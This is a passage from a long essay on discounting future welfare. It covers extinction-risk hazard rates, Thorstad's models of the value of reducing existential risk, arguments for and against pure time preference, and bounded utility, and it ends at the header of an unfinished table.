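| Years from now | Effective hazard rate | Chance of surviving until then | Same chance at a constant 0.505% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.505% | 100% | 100% |
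| 100 | 0.28% | 68% | 60% |
| 200 | 0.13% | 56% | 36% |
| 500 | 0.017% | 48% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.010% | 45% | 0.6% |

The effective rate falls even though both possible rates are constant. At 1% a year, humanity would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years, so if it survives that long, the true rate is almost certainly the lower one. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) compares this to watching a radioactive atom with an unknown half-life. The longer it goes without decaying, the longer you should expect it to last, although the atom hasn't changed.

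A discount rate that falls over time often leads planners to abandon their earlier plans, but one based on the chance of extinction doesn't. Today's planner has already factored in what someone alive in 500 years will have learned from humanity's survival, so the two will agree on the relative weights of any two later years.

The uncertainty matters for Stern's figure of 0.1% too. The critique *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks this figure is at least ten times too high. A planner who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally believable should expect a future of 5,500 years. A constant risk of about 0.018% would give the same expectation, and that is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

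Economists know this pattern from work on interest rates. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, considered a planner who doesn't know what return capital will earn in the distant future. If the return will be either 1% or 5% a year, with equal chances, £1 million in 200 years is worth about £137,000 today at the lower rate and £58 at the higher. The average is about £68,000, nearly all of it from the 1% case. A constant rate of 1.35% would give the same value, and over 1,000 years the equivalent constant rate falls to 1.07%. Freeman, Groom and Pizer trace the case for declining discount rates to this work, and note that Britain and France already use them.

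Weitzman's result for interest rates depends on averaging present values. In 2004 Christian Gollier pointed out that if the planner instead averages what her money would be worth at the end, the highest rate dominates in the long run, and economists argued for years about which method is right. The version for extinction avoids this problem because there is only one way to average chances of survival, which is to weight each by its probability. If there is a 50% chance that humanity's chance of surviving is 90%, that possibility contributes 45 percentage points to the overall chance of survival.

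If the rate could be anything down to zero, the expected future can even be infinite. Ord takes the case in which every value of $h$ between 0 and some maximum $K$ is equally likely. The average chance of surviving for $t$ years is then

$$S(t) = \frac{1-e^{-Kt}}{Kt} \approx \frac{1}{Kt} \quad \text{for large } t.$$

With $K$ = 1%, humanity has about a 10% chance of lasting 1,000 years, a 1% chance of lasting 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of lasting 100,000. Each tenfold increase in the horizon adds about 230 years to humanity's expected future, and this continues without limit, so the total is infinite. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* reports that the expected harm from global warming likewise approaches infinity if the rate for discounting welfare is uncertain and might be close to zero.

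I would not rest much on this infinity, one might say, because it grows so slowly.

If something were certain to end humanity within a billion years, the expected future would be only about 1,670 years, less than in the example with two possible rates. The expected future would also be finite if the risk couldn't fall below some minimum, however small, or if it rose steadily over time.

### What is a century of safety worth?

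The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a long expected future doesn't necessarily make it very valuable to prevent extinction now. He also argues that people who think the risk of extinction is high have the least reason to consider prevention so valuable.

His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century the same value, $v$, and the same risk of extinction, $q$. A century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is

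$$V = v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-q)^i = \frac{v(1-q)}{q}.$$

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries, and with a risk of 0.1% it is worth 999.

Suppose that an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$, from $q$ to $(1-f)q$, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by $fq$. If humanity survives it, it gets this century and everything that follows, worth $v + V = v/q$. The action is therefore worth

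$$fq \times \frac{v}{q} = fv.$$

Halving this century's extinction risk is worth half a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, halving it removes more danger, but the future it protects is shorter by the same proportion. Removing this century's risk entirely is worth only one century.

Measuring the reduction in percentage points further weakens the pessimist's case for reducing extinction risk, because the same reduction is worth less when the risk is higher. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth about half a year if the risk is 20% per century, and 50 years if it is 0.2%.

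Greaves and MacAskill assumed ten billion lives per century, so at a constant extinction risk of 20% per century, preventing an extinction saves 50 billion lives on average. On their other assumptions, $100 spent on AI safety would save 0.05 lives, compared with a trillion lives on their main estimate. That is still twice as many as the same money would save if spent on bednets, but $100 spent on preventing pandemics would save about 0.00001 lives, thousands of times fewer than bednets. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that three common errors have inflated estimates of this kind, perhaps by enough to threaten the case for prioritizing existential risk.

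Uncertainty about the risk does not change this result as long as the risk is the same in every century. The action is worth $fv$ whatever $q$ is, so its expected value is also $fv$. A planner's expected future could be infinite, and removing this century's risk would still be worth only one century, because the worlds with very long futures are those with hardly any risk to remove.

Assuming that later centuries will be better doesn't help much either, unless value grows rapidly and the risk of extinction is low. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth half a century. If value grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth four and a half centuries, and if it grows with the cube, about 60. Cubic growth is roughly what would happen if people settled space in every direction at a constant speed. Under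 cubic growth, the same 10% cut is worth 75 million centuries if the risk is only 0.2%.

Lasting reductions in risk are worth more, though less than you might think. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by 10% in every century is worth just over half a century, and cutting it by 90% is worth 45 centuries.

### A time of perils

The result changes completely if the danger is temporary. Carl Sagan, the astronomer, thought that civilisations might go through a "time of perils" after they become able to destroy themselves and before they learn not to. Suppose that the risk is $q$ for $N$ centuries, including this one, and then falls to a much lower level, $q_l$. Once the danger has passed, the future is worth $V_{\text{safe}} = v(1-q_l)/q_l$, and Thorstad shows that cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ is worth

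$$fv\left[1-(1-q)^N\right] + fq(1-q)^{N-1}\,V_{\text{safe}}.$$

The first part is at most one century. The second is the extra chance of surviving the dangerous period, multiplied by the value of the safe future that follows. This table gives the value, in centuries, of a 10% cut when $q$ is 20%.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
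| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

So the period of danger must be short and the period after it very safe. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first should do almost anything to improve her odds. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does today, so she might as well enjoy the time she has.

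Sagan and Ord hope that the risk will fall as humanity becomes wiser, more patient and more united. Thorstad replies that they don't explain how these changes would reduce it a hundredfold. Even a world government would have less than seven times as many people to protect as China or India does now, since each contains more than 15% of the world's population.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra consumption does them less good and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In his model, the risk first rises and then falls towards zero, as pollution sometimes does when countries develop. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but objects that the risk in the model comes from consumption, while most pessimists worry about technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a device for deflecting asteroids away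 from Earth could deflect them towards it. And the model assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the expense to others.

The objection about technology seems weaker than the one about spending. Even if new technology raises the risk, a rich society has the same reasons to give up some of the technology's benefits for safety. But it may not do so, and governments' record on global problems is not encouraging.

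Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at one in ten thousand per century, and existential risk overall at one in six. An engineered virus could travel to Mars with the colonists. Settlements many light years apart might offer real protection, but only after thousands of years.

Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage the risks. This omission is large because many pessimists expect most of this century's risk to come from AI. If that risk falls mainly in the period when people first build such systems, it is temporary. But technology will keep advancing, and later inventions could be more dangerous than anything we have now.

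Even a small chance that extinction risk will fall can make reducing it now much more valuable. Suppose a planner thinks there is a nine in ten chance that the risk stays at 20% per century for ever, and a one in ten chance that it drops to 0.01% per century after two centuries. Cutting this century's risk by 10% is then worth about 16 centuries, nearly all of it because of the less likely possibility. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to think humanity either very likely or very unlikely to survive for a billion years. If Beckstead is right, a very long future is probable enough to make Thorstad's constant-risk figures far too low. Thorstad's formula is correct, but it applies to someone who is almost sure that the risk will never fall.

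### When choices change the risk

A planner who uses the hazard rate as a fixed discount rate cannot evaluate policies that change that rate. Suppose that asteroid defences would permanently lower the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.09%, which would lengthen the expected future from 1,000 to 1,111 years. A planner who discounts at a fixed 0.1% would find no benefit, because the defences don't improve any year that humanity survives to see. The defences fail Mintz-Woo's conditions because the risk is no longer outside the model.

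A planner can therefore discount for extinction when choosing between projects such as railways and flood barriers, but she can't use that discount rate to answer the argument for preventing extinction. To answer it, she needs a forecast of how the risk will change over time, with and without her efforts to reduce it.

Some comparisons don't require one. Let $W$ be the expected value of everything after this century if humanity survives it, and let $p$ be the chance that it does. Ignoring what happens within this century, raising that chance by $\Delta p$ is worth $\Delta p \times W$. Making every later century better by a fraction $x$ is worth $pxW$. They are equally good if

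$$x = \frac{\Delta p}{p}.$$

If $p$ is 80%, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth as much as improving all later welfare by 1.25%. This is true whether humanity can expect another five centuries or another million, because $W$ cancels from both sides. Similarly, a planner choosing between two methods of reducing this century's risk can choose the one that reduces it more for the same money, without knowing $W$.

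Helping people alive now produces an amount of welfare that doesn't depend on $W$. To compare that with preventing extinction, the planner has to know how large $W$ is, which depends on how dangerous later centuries will be. Bostrom's exchange rate between risk and delay also depends on that later danger, because he assumed that a civilisation that settled the stars would last until they burned out. The pattern of future risk therefore matters most when choosing between present and future welfare.

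Our influence can also fade while humanity carries on. A treaty signed today might prevent a war in 2100, but by 2600 some other event may have made the treaty irrelevant. Tarsney's "The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism" models this by assuming that an action becomes less likely to still make a difference as time passes. If an effect has a 0.4% chance of being wiped out each year, on top of a 0.1% risk of extinction, the rates add up to 0.5%, and the effect lasts 200 years on average instead of 1,000.

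Fading acts like a discount rate, and uncertainty about it has the same consequences. If welfare grows with the cube of time as people settle space, the value of a lasting difference is proportional to $1/(h+m)^4$, where $m$ is the yearly rate of fading. Halving the combined rate then multiplies this value by 16, and dividing the rate by ten multiplies it by 10,000. Tarsney finds that some plausible parameter values favour helping people now. But once he allows for uncertainty about the parameters, even a very small credence in values that favour the far future reverses the result, provided the planner is willing to act on tiny probabilities of enormous gains.

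## Is it right to value welfare less because it comes later?

Extinction risk and fading effects reduce the good a planner can expect to do in the distant future, but any welfare that does occur then still counts in full. She could protect the present more directly by adopting a positive rate of pure time preference, δ, which gives later welfare a lower weight. Most philosophers who have written about this think it would be wrong. In *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, Lloyd (2021) lists more than twenty works that reject the idea, then defends a version of it.

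### The case for ignoring dates

The case for ignoring when welfare occurs is easiest to see within a single life. If you turn down a holiday next year for a worse one this year, only because it is sooner, you get less out of your life. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* traces this idea from Spinoza and Adam Smith to Sidgwick and John Rawls. Sidgwick thought timing also doesn't matter when comparing the welfare of different people.

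Ramsey called discounting later enjoyment "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. He may not always have believed this. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, quote another piece of his, published in 1931. In it he writes that the world will eventually cool and everything will die, but that "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing".

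Non-utilitarians can also agree with Sidgwick. Nordhaus blamed Stern's low δ on the British utilitarian tradition, but Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive δ’?*, points out that Rawls, utilitarianism's best-known critic, also found no grounds for pure time preference. Simon Caney, also a critic of utilitarianism, argues that being born later doesn't make people less deserving or their needs less pressing.

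*“Future generations” are already here* (2012) points out that many of the people who lose from discounting are already alive. Suppose a mother is 25 years older than her daughter and their lives are equally long and good. At δ = 3%, each year of the daughter's life counts for less than half as much as her mother's year at the same age, because it comes 25 years later, and few mothers would accept that weighting.

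In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, calculated that if the weight on welfare falls by 5% every year, sparing one person torture today is as important as sparing 168 people the same torture in a century. (With weights of $1/1.05^t$ the number is 131.) Over 4,490 years, one person outweighs a googol people, which is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros. He also applied the discount to the past, where it implies that someone with this preference should be willing to burn more than 1.2 billion people in 2008 to save the philosopher Giordano Bruno from the stake in 1600.

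The Bruno example is a problem only for someone who thinks earlier welfare is better in itself. A person who cares most about her own time, and less about other times in either direction, would give Bruno a low weight too. The best defences of pure time preference are of this kind. They rest on the idea that people owe more to those close to them in time, or may care more about them, not on the idea that later lives are worth less.

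### What the discount rate stands in for

In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Cowen and Parfit argue that each of the usual reasons for discounting is a reason to take account of something that is only correlated with time.

- *Later effects are less certain.* Then a planner should use their probabilities, since some distant effects, like the radioactivity of nuclear waste, are almost certain.
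- *Money can grow in the meantime.* Then she should count the lost returns as a cost. But if an airport destroys a beautiful valley, people lose the pleasure of walking there each year, and they could never have put that pleasure in a bank.
- *Later people will be richer.* Then she should give less weight to extra goods for rich people, whenever they live. Some later people will be poor, and a discount by date would count them for less too.
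- *Most voters want a discount.* That may settle what a democratic government does, but it doesn't show that the voters are right, and people who aren't born yet can't vote.
- *People have special duties to those close to them.* Then she should give extra weight to those people.

(They treat a sixth reason, that the present would otherwise have to sacrifice too much, as a claim about the limits of duty.)

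A discount rate goes badly wrong when the consideration it stands in for doesn't change steadily with time. Suppose a waste store will certainly leak in 300 years and injure 1,000 people, who will be no richer than we are and will have no cure. None of the first three reasons applies, yet at δ = 3% the 1,000 injuries together count for less than one injury today.

Beard and Kaczmarek dispute the point about poor people in the future. The poor of 2200 may live alongside people far richer than anyone alive now, who could help them with much less sacrifice. They suggest it would have been unfair to ask wealthy Victorians to make sacrifices for today's poor when today's billionaires can help them so much more easily. This is a good reply if growth continues and the rich are willing to help, but it concerns who else could help, which again is a separate question from when someone lives.

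### Plans that fall apart

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz considered a person who weights each future date by its distance from the present and recalculates her plan as the present moves on. He proved that only exponential weights, which fall by the same percentage each year, ensure that she never changes her plan just because time has passed.

Suppose instead that welfare $t$ years away has a weight of $1/(1+t/10)$, so that it counts for a half after ten years, a third after twenty and a quarter after thirty. In 2030 a planner can put money aside to save either 100 people in 2050 or 150 people in 2060. She values the first option at 100/3, or about 33, and the second at 150/4 = 37.5, so she chooses 2060. But when 2050 arrives, the 100 people have full weight, while the 150 are still ten years away and count as 75. She now spends the money on the 100, even though she has learned nothing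 new.

Many economists concluded from Strotz's proof that exponential discounting is the only rational kind. But equal weighting is exponential discounting at a rate of zero, so the proof restricts the shape of a discount without giving any reason to prefer a positive rate.

*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* argues that even this restriction needs an extra assumption. In experiments, many people take $100 now over $120 in a week, but would wait the extra week if both payments were a year away. Someone with these preferences contradicts herself only if she takes the $100 when the year is up. To predict that she will, we have to assume that she will feel the same about a week's delay then as she does now. In the few experiments that have checked this assumption, it was false for a substantial number of people.

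A planner could also avoid reversals by tying her weights to calendar dates instead of distances from the present. But then people in 2130 would have to keep using weights that favour people in 2030, and it is hard to see why they should.

### Caring more about our children than about their descendants

Stern described partiality towards nearer generations as the only ethical argument for a positive δ that is even somewhat persuasive. Mogensen develops it under the name "discounting for kinship". The next generation consists of our children, nephews and nieces, the one after that of our grandchildren and their cousins, and so on. Most people think they are allowed, and perhaps obliged, to care more about close relatives than distant ones.

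This is also his reply to Caney. A man can care more about his wife than about a stranger without thinking the stranger has a lower moral status. Likewise, caring less about people in 2300 doesn't have to mean thinking they matter less.

One of Parfit's two objections was that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harms, so kinship couldn't justify discounting the victims of our pollution. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. Many people would divert a runaway trolley from five strangers onto one stranger, but would think it much worse, or even forbidden, to divert it onto their own child.

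Parfit's other objection does more to limit the discount. The extra concern we have for relatives comes on top of the concern we owe to everyone. As kinship fades, the extra part shrinks to nothing, but the basic part stays. Suppose that a stranger counts for 1 and a member of the next generation for 2, and that the extra part halves with each generation after that. The weights are then

$$2,\quad 1.5,\quad 1.25,\quad 1.125,\ \dots$$

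and they never fall below 1. If a generation lasts 30 years, the discount rate starts at about 1% a year, falls to 0.6% for the following generation and 0.35% for the one after that, and keeps falling towards zero. Even the most distant descendants count half as much as our children.

Mogensen accepts that the discount rate must decline, and uses the same reasoning to test how far the weight could fall. A constant rate of 1.5% would give the welfare of someone living in 500 years a weight of 1/1,710. We should never care less about our descendants than about strangers, so people could accept that weight only if they valued a benefit to one of their own above the same benefit to each of 1,710 strangers alive today. He thinks this would take excessive clan loyalty.

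The argument also seems to apply only to relatives. When people in rich countries choose between cutting emissions and paying for clean water in poor countries today, they would be helping strangers either way, so kinship gives them no reason to favour those alive now. Mogensen replies that climate policy is a decision for the whole world community. Suppose that two parents can save two of three drowning children only by working together, and that each has one child in the water. Together they have most reason to save their own two, although neither has any special reason to prefer the other's child to the third. In the same way, humanity as a whole may have more reason to care about the next generation, its children, than about later ones.

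That may be right for a global treaty, but it doesn't help an individual government or donor choose between strangers. Kinship is also a poor reason for people alive now to put themselves first, since parents often give up a good deal for their children. It therefore doesn't support the first step of an ordinary discount, which values our children's welfare below our own, and most of the saving problem arises at that step.

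Mogensen's discount concerns what people have reason to do because of who they are. It doesn't make a world with happy people in 2300 any less good. He notes that economists need not read the weighted sum as an impartial measure of goodness, and that a society could use it to express its own loyalties. But the sum would then rank outcomes only from that society's point of view.

### Two missiles

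Lloyd goes further than Mogensen. He argues that nearness in time always strengthens the duty to save people, even strangers, and can make saving the larger number wrong.

Lloyd imagines someone who will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker and can stop only one of two missiles. The first will kill all 5,000 people in a town in five days, and the second will kill 6,000 people in another town in seventy years. Many of the people Lloyd asked would stop the first missile. An ordinary discount rate above about 0.26% a year would also favor stopping the first.

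The survey evidence is mixed. In a 2003 study by the psychologist Shane Frederick, 64% of people said that a death from pollution in 100 years is as bad as one next year. Lloyd replies that these people were judging how bad the deaths are, whereas his claim is about duty. When Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to be as good as saving 100 now, the median answer was 324, which is a discount of about 1.2% a year. But Frederick suspected that people took the question as a hint that later lives should count for less, and that they doubted whether the later lives would really be saved.

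Lloyd thinks nearness in time matters even between strangers, because people who are close in time share responsibility for much of the same future. He considers this sharing a relationship, rather like friendship or common nationality, that strengthens their duties to each other. He calls everything a person can still influence her region of moral concern, which shrinks as time passes because nobody can change the past. The woman in the bunker now and the people of the first town in five days' time can both affect much of what happens over the next seventy years. By the time the people of the second town are in danger, they can affect none of it.

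This lets him answer the common objection that distance in time should matter no more than distance in space. Two people who need rescuing at the same moment share equally in the rescuer's burden wherever they are, so the argument gives no reason to favour the one who lives closer. Oddly, it also implies that nearness in time can't strengthen our duty to help animals, because they have no duties and so share no burden with anyone.

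Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that a shared burden creates this kind of bond. A divorced father shares many duties with his ex-wife that he doesn't share with their daughter, such as the duty to look after the daughter. If he can rescue only one of them from a fire, he obviously shouldn't choose his ex-wife because of these shared duties. Lloyd avoids the example by counting only what people could influence, whatever their actual duties, but it is even less clear why a merely possible burden should create a bond.

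The reaction to the missiles also has a simpler explanation. The second town has seventy years to move out or find another way to disarm the missile. Lloyd's description rules out both possibilities, but people may not be able to ignore them.

Like Mogensen, Lloyd thinks the weight must level off above zero, because everyone has some duty to save anyone. He says no distance in time could make it right to save one person today instead of a billion people later. He considers a donor with $3,500, which could save one life from malaria or, on the most favourable published estimate, add 500 future lives in expectation by reducing the risk of extinction from biotechnology. The donor should save the life from malaria if the weight on the far future is below 1/500, and Lloyd finds a weight that low reasonably plausible.

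But this works only because 500 is a small number. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, preventing pandemics does eight billion times as much good as buying bednets. If one person today can never outweigh a billion people later, each later person must get at least a billionth of the weight of a person today, and preventing pandemics still does at least eight times as much good. Lloyd's discount can therefore undermine the argument from extinction risk only if the future contains fairly few people.

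### Who else could help?

Beard and Kaczmarek start from the undisputed fact that we can help people in 2200, but they can't help us.

They compare this to a mining accident. Injured miners lie in two shafts, A and B, joined by a tunnel that people can use only to go from A to B. You are in A and can help one person. People from both shafts can help the miners in B, but only people already in A can help the miners there. If every rescuer treated all the injured alike, the miners in B would receive more care, so rescuers in A should give priority to their own shaft. The priority is stronger if A has few rescuers and B has many. If two people could save one trapped miner and one of them refuses, only the other is left to do it, but if 200 people could save 100 trapped miners, 100 of them could refuse and every miner could still be saved.

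They also argue that it is unfair to make people do more just because they are well placed to do it. Suppose a miner climbing out of a shaft passes others who are trapped. She can reach them more easily than people on the surface can, but she can still reasonably expect those people to come down and share the work. Similarly, early generations can do a lot of good cheaply because their investments have longer to grow, but it would be unfair to leave the whole job to them for that reason.

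Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that people should have to pay for a later benefit only if it is greater than the cost compounded at the long-term interest rate. At 4%, a benefit in a century would have to be 50 times the cost, and a benefit in 500 years more than 300 million times. This test seems too strict. Interest rates are high partly because people expect to be richer later, and being richer is no reason for their welfare to count less.

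The argument about helpers is better than the test. It gives no fixed yearly discount rate, because the discount depends on how many other people could help and whether they will. Beard and Kaczmarek admit that they have no answer yet for cases where we know later people won't help. They also deny that present welfare is worth more than future welfare, so their discount, like Lloyd's and Mogensen's, concerns how people should divide their care.

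Discounting later welfare weakens the case for preventing extinction much less than the case for saving, because a later generation can add to its own wealth but can't undo an earlier extinction. Beard and Kaczmarek add that a discount makes small improvements to the future unimportant while leaving the difference between some future and none very large. This depends on the rate. At δ = 3%, an endless future at today's level of welfare is worth 33 years of the present, so cutting the risk of immediate extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth about twelve days of everyone's current welfare, which is a great deal. With equal weights and a million years ahead, the same cut would be worth a thousand years.

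### Cooperation and bargains

In *Climate Ethics* (2017), the philosopher Joseph Heath says that rejecting all pure time preference has "either absurd or extremely radical implications". His first argument uses reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. If equal weights require a poor generation to save half its income for richer ones, that counts against them. But particular cases can also count against pure time preference, so someone who uses this method to defend it also has to accept, or explain away, the example of the 168 victims of torture.

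Heath also argues from cooperation between generations. Each generation looks after its children and its ageing parents, and relies on the next to do the same. If duties come from taking part in such arrangements, they are strongest between generations that overlap. We are connected to people in 2500 only through the generations in between. Suppose that concern falls by 20% with each generation. With 30-year generations, that is a discount of about 0.7% a year, and the weight on later people's welfare eventually falls towards zero unless people also owe something to those outside the arrangement. They surely do, since burying waste that leaks in 2500 would harm people with whom we have never cooperated. Heath's later chapter, *Positive Social Time Preference*, offers three arguments, but there too he aims to show only that discounting may be permissible.

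The economist Robin Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that we don't seem to care much about our ancestors. We can't give the dead better experiences, but we can still give them some of what they wanted, such as being remembered and revered, and we do little of this. Hanson concluded that people at different times have conflicting interests and should make deals, in which we invest for the future and later people agree to remember us.

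People in 2200 can't sign such an agreement, and nothing would make them honor it once they had the money. Hanson's observation also isn't strong evidence of pure time preference, since people may neglect the wishes of the dead because they think the dead no longer benefit from having them met. Even if it shows how people feel about other times, it doesn't show that the feeling is right or imply a particular discount rate.

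### Does a constant rate protect the present?

Set aside whether a constant positive δ is justified, and ask whether it would solve the original problem. Goetz (2011), in *Rationalists don’t care about the future*, imagined a civilisation that spreads from the centre of the galaxy at the speed of light. Because the galaxy is roughly a flat disc, the number of stars the civilisation has reached, and so the value it produces each year, grows at first with the square of time. Goetz took his discount from returns on investment and let the weight halve every ten years, a rate of about 6.9% a year. Leaving out a constant factor, the total value is

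$$\int_0^\infty t^2 e^{-at}\,dt = \frac{2}{a^3} \approx 6{,}006, \quad\text{where } a = \frac{\ln 2}{10} \approx 0.069.$$

Goetz reported that the first ten years account for about 5,805 of this, or 96.7%, leaving only 3.3% for the rest of time. He had the two the wrong way round. The share that falls within the first $T$ years is

$$1 - e^{-aT}\left(1 + aT + \frac{(aT)^2}{2}\right),$$

which is 3.3% for the first ten years and about 97% for the first century. The first decade holds so little because the civilisation has barely started to spread. The year with the highest discounted value is about the 29th.

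His general point survives the correction. Over long periods, an exponential discount overwhelms any growth that follows a power of time, whether a square, a cube or something higher. In his example, everything after the first 500 years makes up less than a trillionth of the total. (If welfare itself could grow exponentially for ever, at a rate of δ or more, the total would be infinite despite the discount.)

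The next table uses the same model with lower rates.

| δ | Share in the first 10 years | First 100 years | First 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9% | 3.3% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 3% | 0.4% | 58% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 8% | 99.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.00002% | 0.02% | 8% |

No single discount rate gives a large share of the value to the present and a meaningful share to people living a thousand years from now. At 1%, the first century gets only 8% of the value, and people living a few centuries from now dominate the calculation. At 6.9%, the first century gets nearly all of the value.

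Discounting to lower the saving rate leads to the same difficulty. Arrow would have needed a discount rate of 3.1% a year to bring saving down to Britain's 15%. At that rate, one death today outweighs 22 deaths a century from now and more than five million deaths 500 years from now. If a saving rate of two thirds seems absurd, that has to be weighed against these ratios.

Goetz expected readers to say they care about the distant future, and replied that few people act as if they do. But market returns are weak evidence of how much people value later welfare. A commenter on his post pointed out that an investor who cared only about some good in the distant future would still demand the market return on a loan today, because she could use the money to buy more of that good later.

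### Rates that fall over time

If every constant discount rate is either too weak or too strong, a planner might use a rate that starts high and falls, as Mogensen and Lloyd both recommend. She could also favour only people in a certain period, counting everyone who lives in the next hundred years double and treating all later people alike. Both approaches favour the near future but still give people in a million years a fixed minimum weight.

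Neither is exponential, so both lead to the reversals that Strotz described. Lloyd thinks these reversals are acceptable. He imagines a man who is setting up a charitable foundation. The man's wife is an archaeologist, but he knows that he will one day be a widower and marry a cancer researcher. Today he has reason to commit the foundation's money permanently to a museum for his wife's discoveries, though he knows that he will later have reason to spend it on cancer research. His duties change because his relationships do, and that isn't irrational. Mogensen adds that the people who make a plan and the people who abandon it may belong to different generations, in which case their disagreement doesn't make either group inconsistent.

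This is a fair defence against the charge of irrationality, but the conflict can still lead to fewer people being saved. In the earlier example, the planner in 2030 wanted to save 150 people in 2060, while her successors in 2050 would rather save 100 people in 2050. Suppose she could instead save 35 people now. She values saving the 150 as much as saving 37.5 people now, and saving the 100 as much as saving 33, so she ranks the 35 between them. If she can't stop her successors from spending the money in 2050, she should spend it now, and 35 people will be saved instead of 150. She could put the money in a trust that nobody can open before 2060, but then 100 people would die in 2050 whom her successors could have saved with it.

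Falling discount rates also protect present welfare less than you might expect, because the minimum weight applies to so many future people. Counting welfare in the next century double would halve the advantage of preventing pandemics on Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, from eight billion times to four billion. In an endless future, a permanent gain of 1 unit per period outweighs a sacrifice of 1,000 units now even if later periods have a weight of 1/1,000, though it takes about a million periods instead of a thousand.

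In Nakano and Nishimura's model, the first of a thousand generations gets 0.1% of the available goods if all generations count equally. If every later generation counts for a tenth as much as the first, the first gets about 1%. For the first to get 20%, every later generation, starting with its children, would have to count for about 1/250 as much as the people alive now.

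## Does a bounded utility function protect the present?

A planner could use a bounded utility function instead of giving later welfare a lower weight. Such a function puts a ceiling on how much a whole history can be worth, however much welfare it contains. With a low enough ceiling, a tiny chance of an enormous future no longer outweighs everything else. But this helps people alive now less than you might expect.

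### Two kinds of ceiling

The ceiling could apply to each period. Ramsey's bliss was a limit of this kind, since he assumed that people can enjoy themselves only so much in a year. A ceiling on each period doesn't limit the total. If welfare can't exceed 10 units a year, a million years can still contain 10 million units, and an endless future with just 1 unit a year adds up to infinity.

The ceiling could instead apply to the total. Let $W$ be the welfare of everyone at every date, added up with equal weights, and suppose that the planner maximises the expected value of

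$$U = K\left(1-e^{-W/K}\right),$$

where $K$ is the ceiling. The first few units count almost in full. When $W$ reaches $K$, utility is 63% of the way to the ceiling and another unit adds only 0.37. When $W$ is ten times $K$, another unit adds 0.00005. Dates play no part in this. Moving a unit of welfare from 2030 to 2230 leaves $W$ unchanged, and so leaves $U$ unchanged too.

An endless future now has a finite value, but one unit a year for ever and two units a year for ever both have a value of exactly $K$, so the planner can't rank one above the other unless she also compares running totals. There is still no best date for the village feast, which improves by one unit for every year it is delayed. But if $K$ is a million, the value of a feast in ten million years is within 0.005% of the ceiling, so she can choose that date knowing that no later one is noticeably better.

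### Long shots and certain gains

Suppose that $K = 10^6$ and that the total so far is zero. The table compares three options.

| Option | Expected welfare | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit now, for certain | 1 | 0.9999995 |
| A $10^{-10}$ chance of $10^{15}$ units | 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 2 units later, for certain | 2 | 1.999998 |

An agent who adds up welfare takes the gamble, because she values it at 100,000 times the sure unit, while the bounded agent takes the sure unit. A bigger prize would not change the bounded agent's mind, since even an infinite one adds at most a million units of utility, and a $10^{-10}$ chance of that is worth 0.0001 units. She will give up a sure unit only if the chance of winning is better than about $1/K$, or one in a million.

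But she also prefers two certain units later to one unit now, whether they come next year or in a million years. Utility rises whenever total welfare rises, so she ranks plans with certain results in the same order whatever $K$ is. In the constant-return model with η = 2 and no uncertainty, she should still save half her income. The bound also makes little difference when the risks are ordinary. A 60% chance of two later units is worth almost exactly 1.2 units to her, so she prefers it to one unit now.

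A ceiling on the total therefore limits gambles and removes infinite values, but it does not favour the present when later gains are certain.

### What is survival worth?

If utility has a ceiling $K$, the value of preventing extinction depends on $K$. Suppose that humanity will have far more than $K$ units of welfare ahead of it if it survives this century. Survival then takes total utility almost to the ceiling, so raising the chance of survival by $\Delta p$ is worth about $\Delta p \times K$, whether the future would hold a trillion lives or $10^{24}$.

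The ceiling lowers the value of helping people now as well. If humanity survives, the total will end up near $K$ whatever the planner does today, and an extra unit now adds almost nothing. The extra unit makes a real difference only if humanity dies out, so its expected value is about $q$. Preventing extinction is the better choice if

$$\Delta p \times K > q.$$

(Welfare in the past scales down both sides equally, so she can start counting from today.)

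The next table measures welfare in lives. It uses Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, which imply that $100 lowers the risk of extinction by $1.8 \times 10^{-16}$ if spent on pandemics and by $10^{-12}$ if spent on AI safety. The chance of extinction, $q$, is one in six.

| Ceiling, $K$ | Bednets | Preventing pandemics | Making AI safe |
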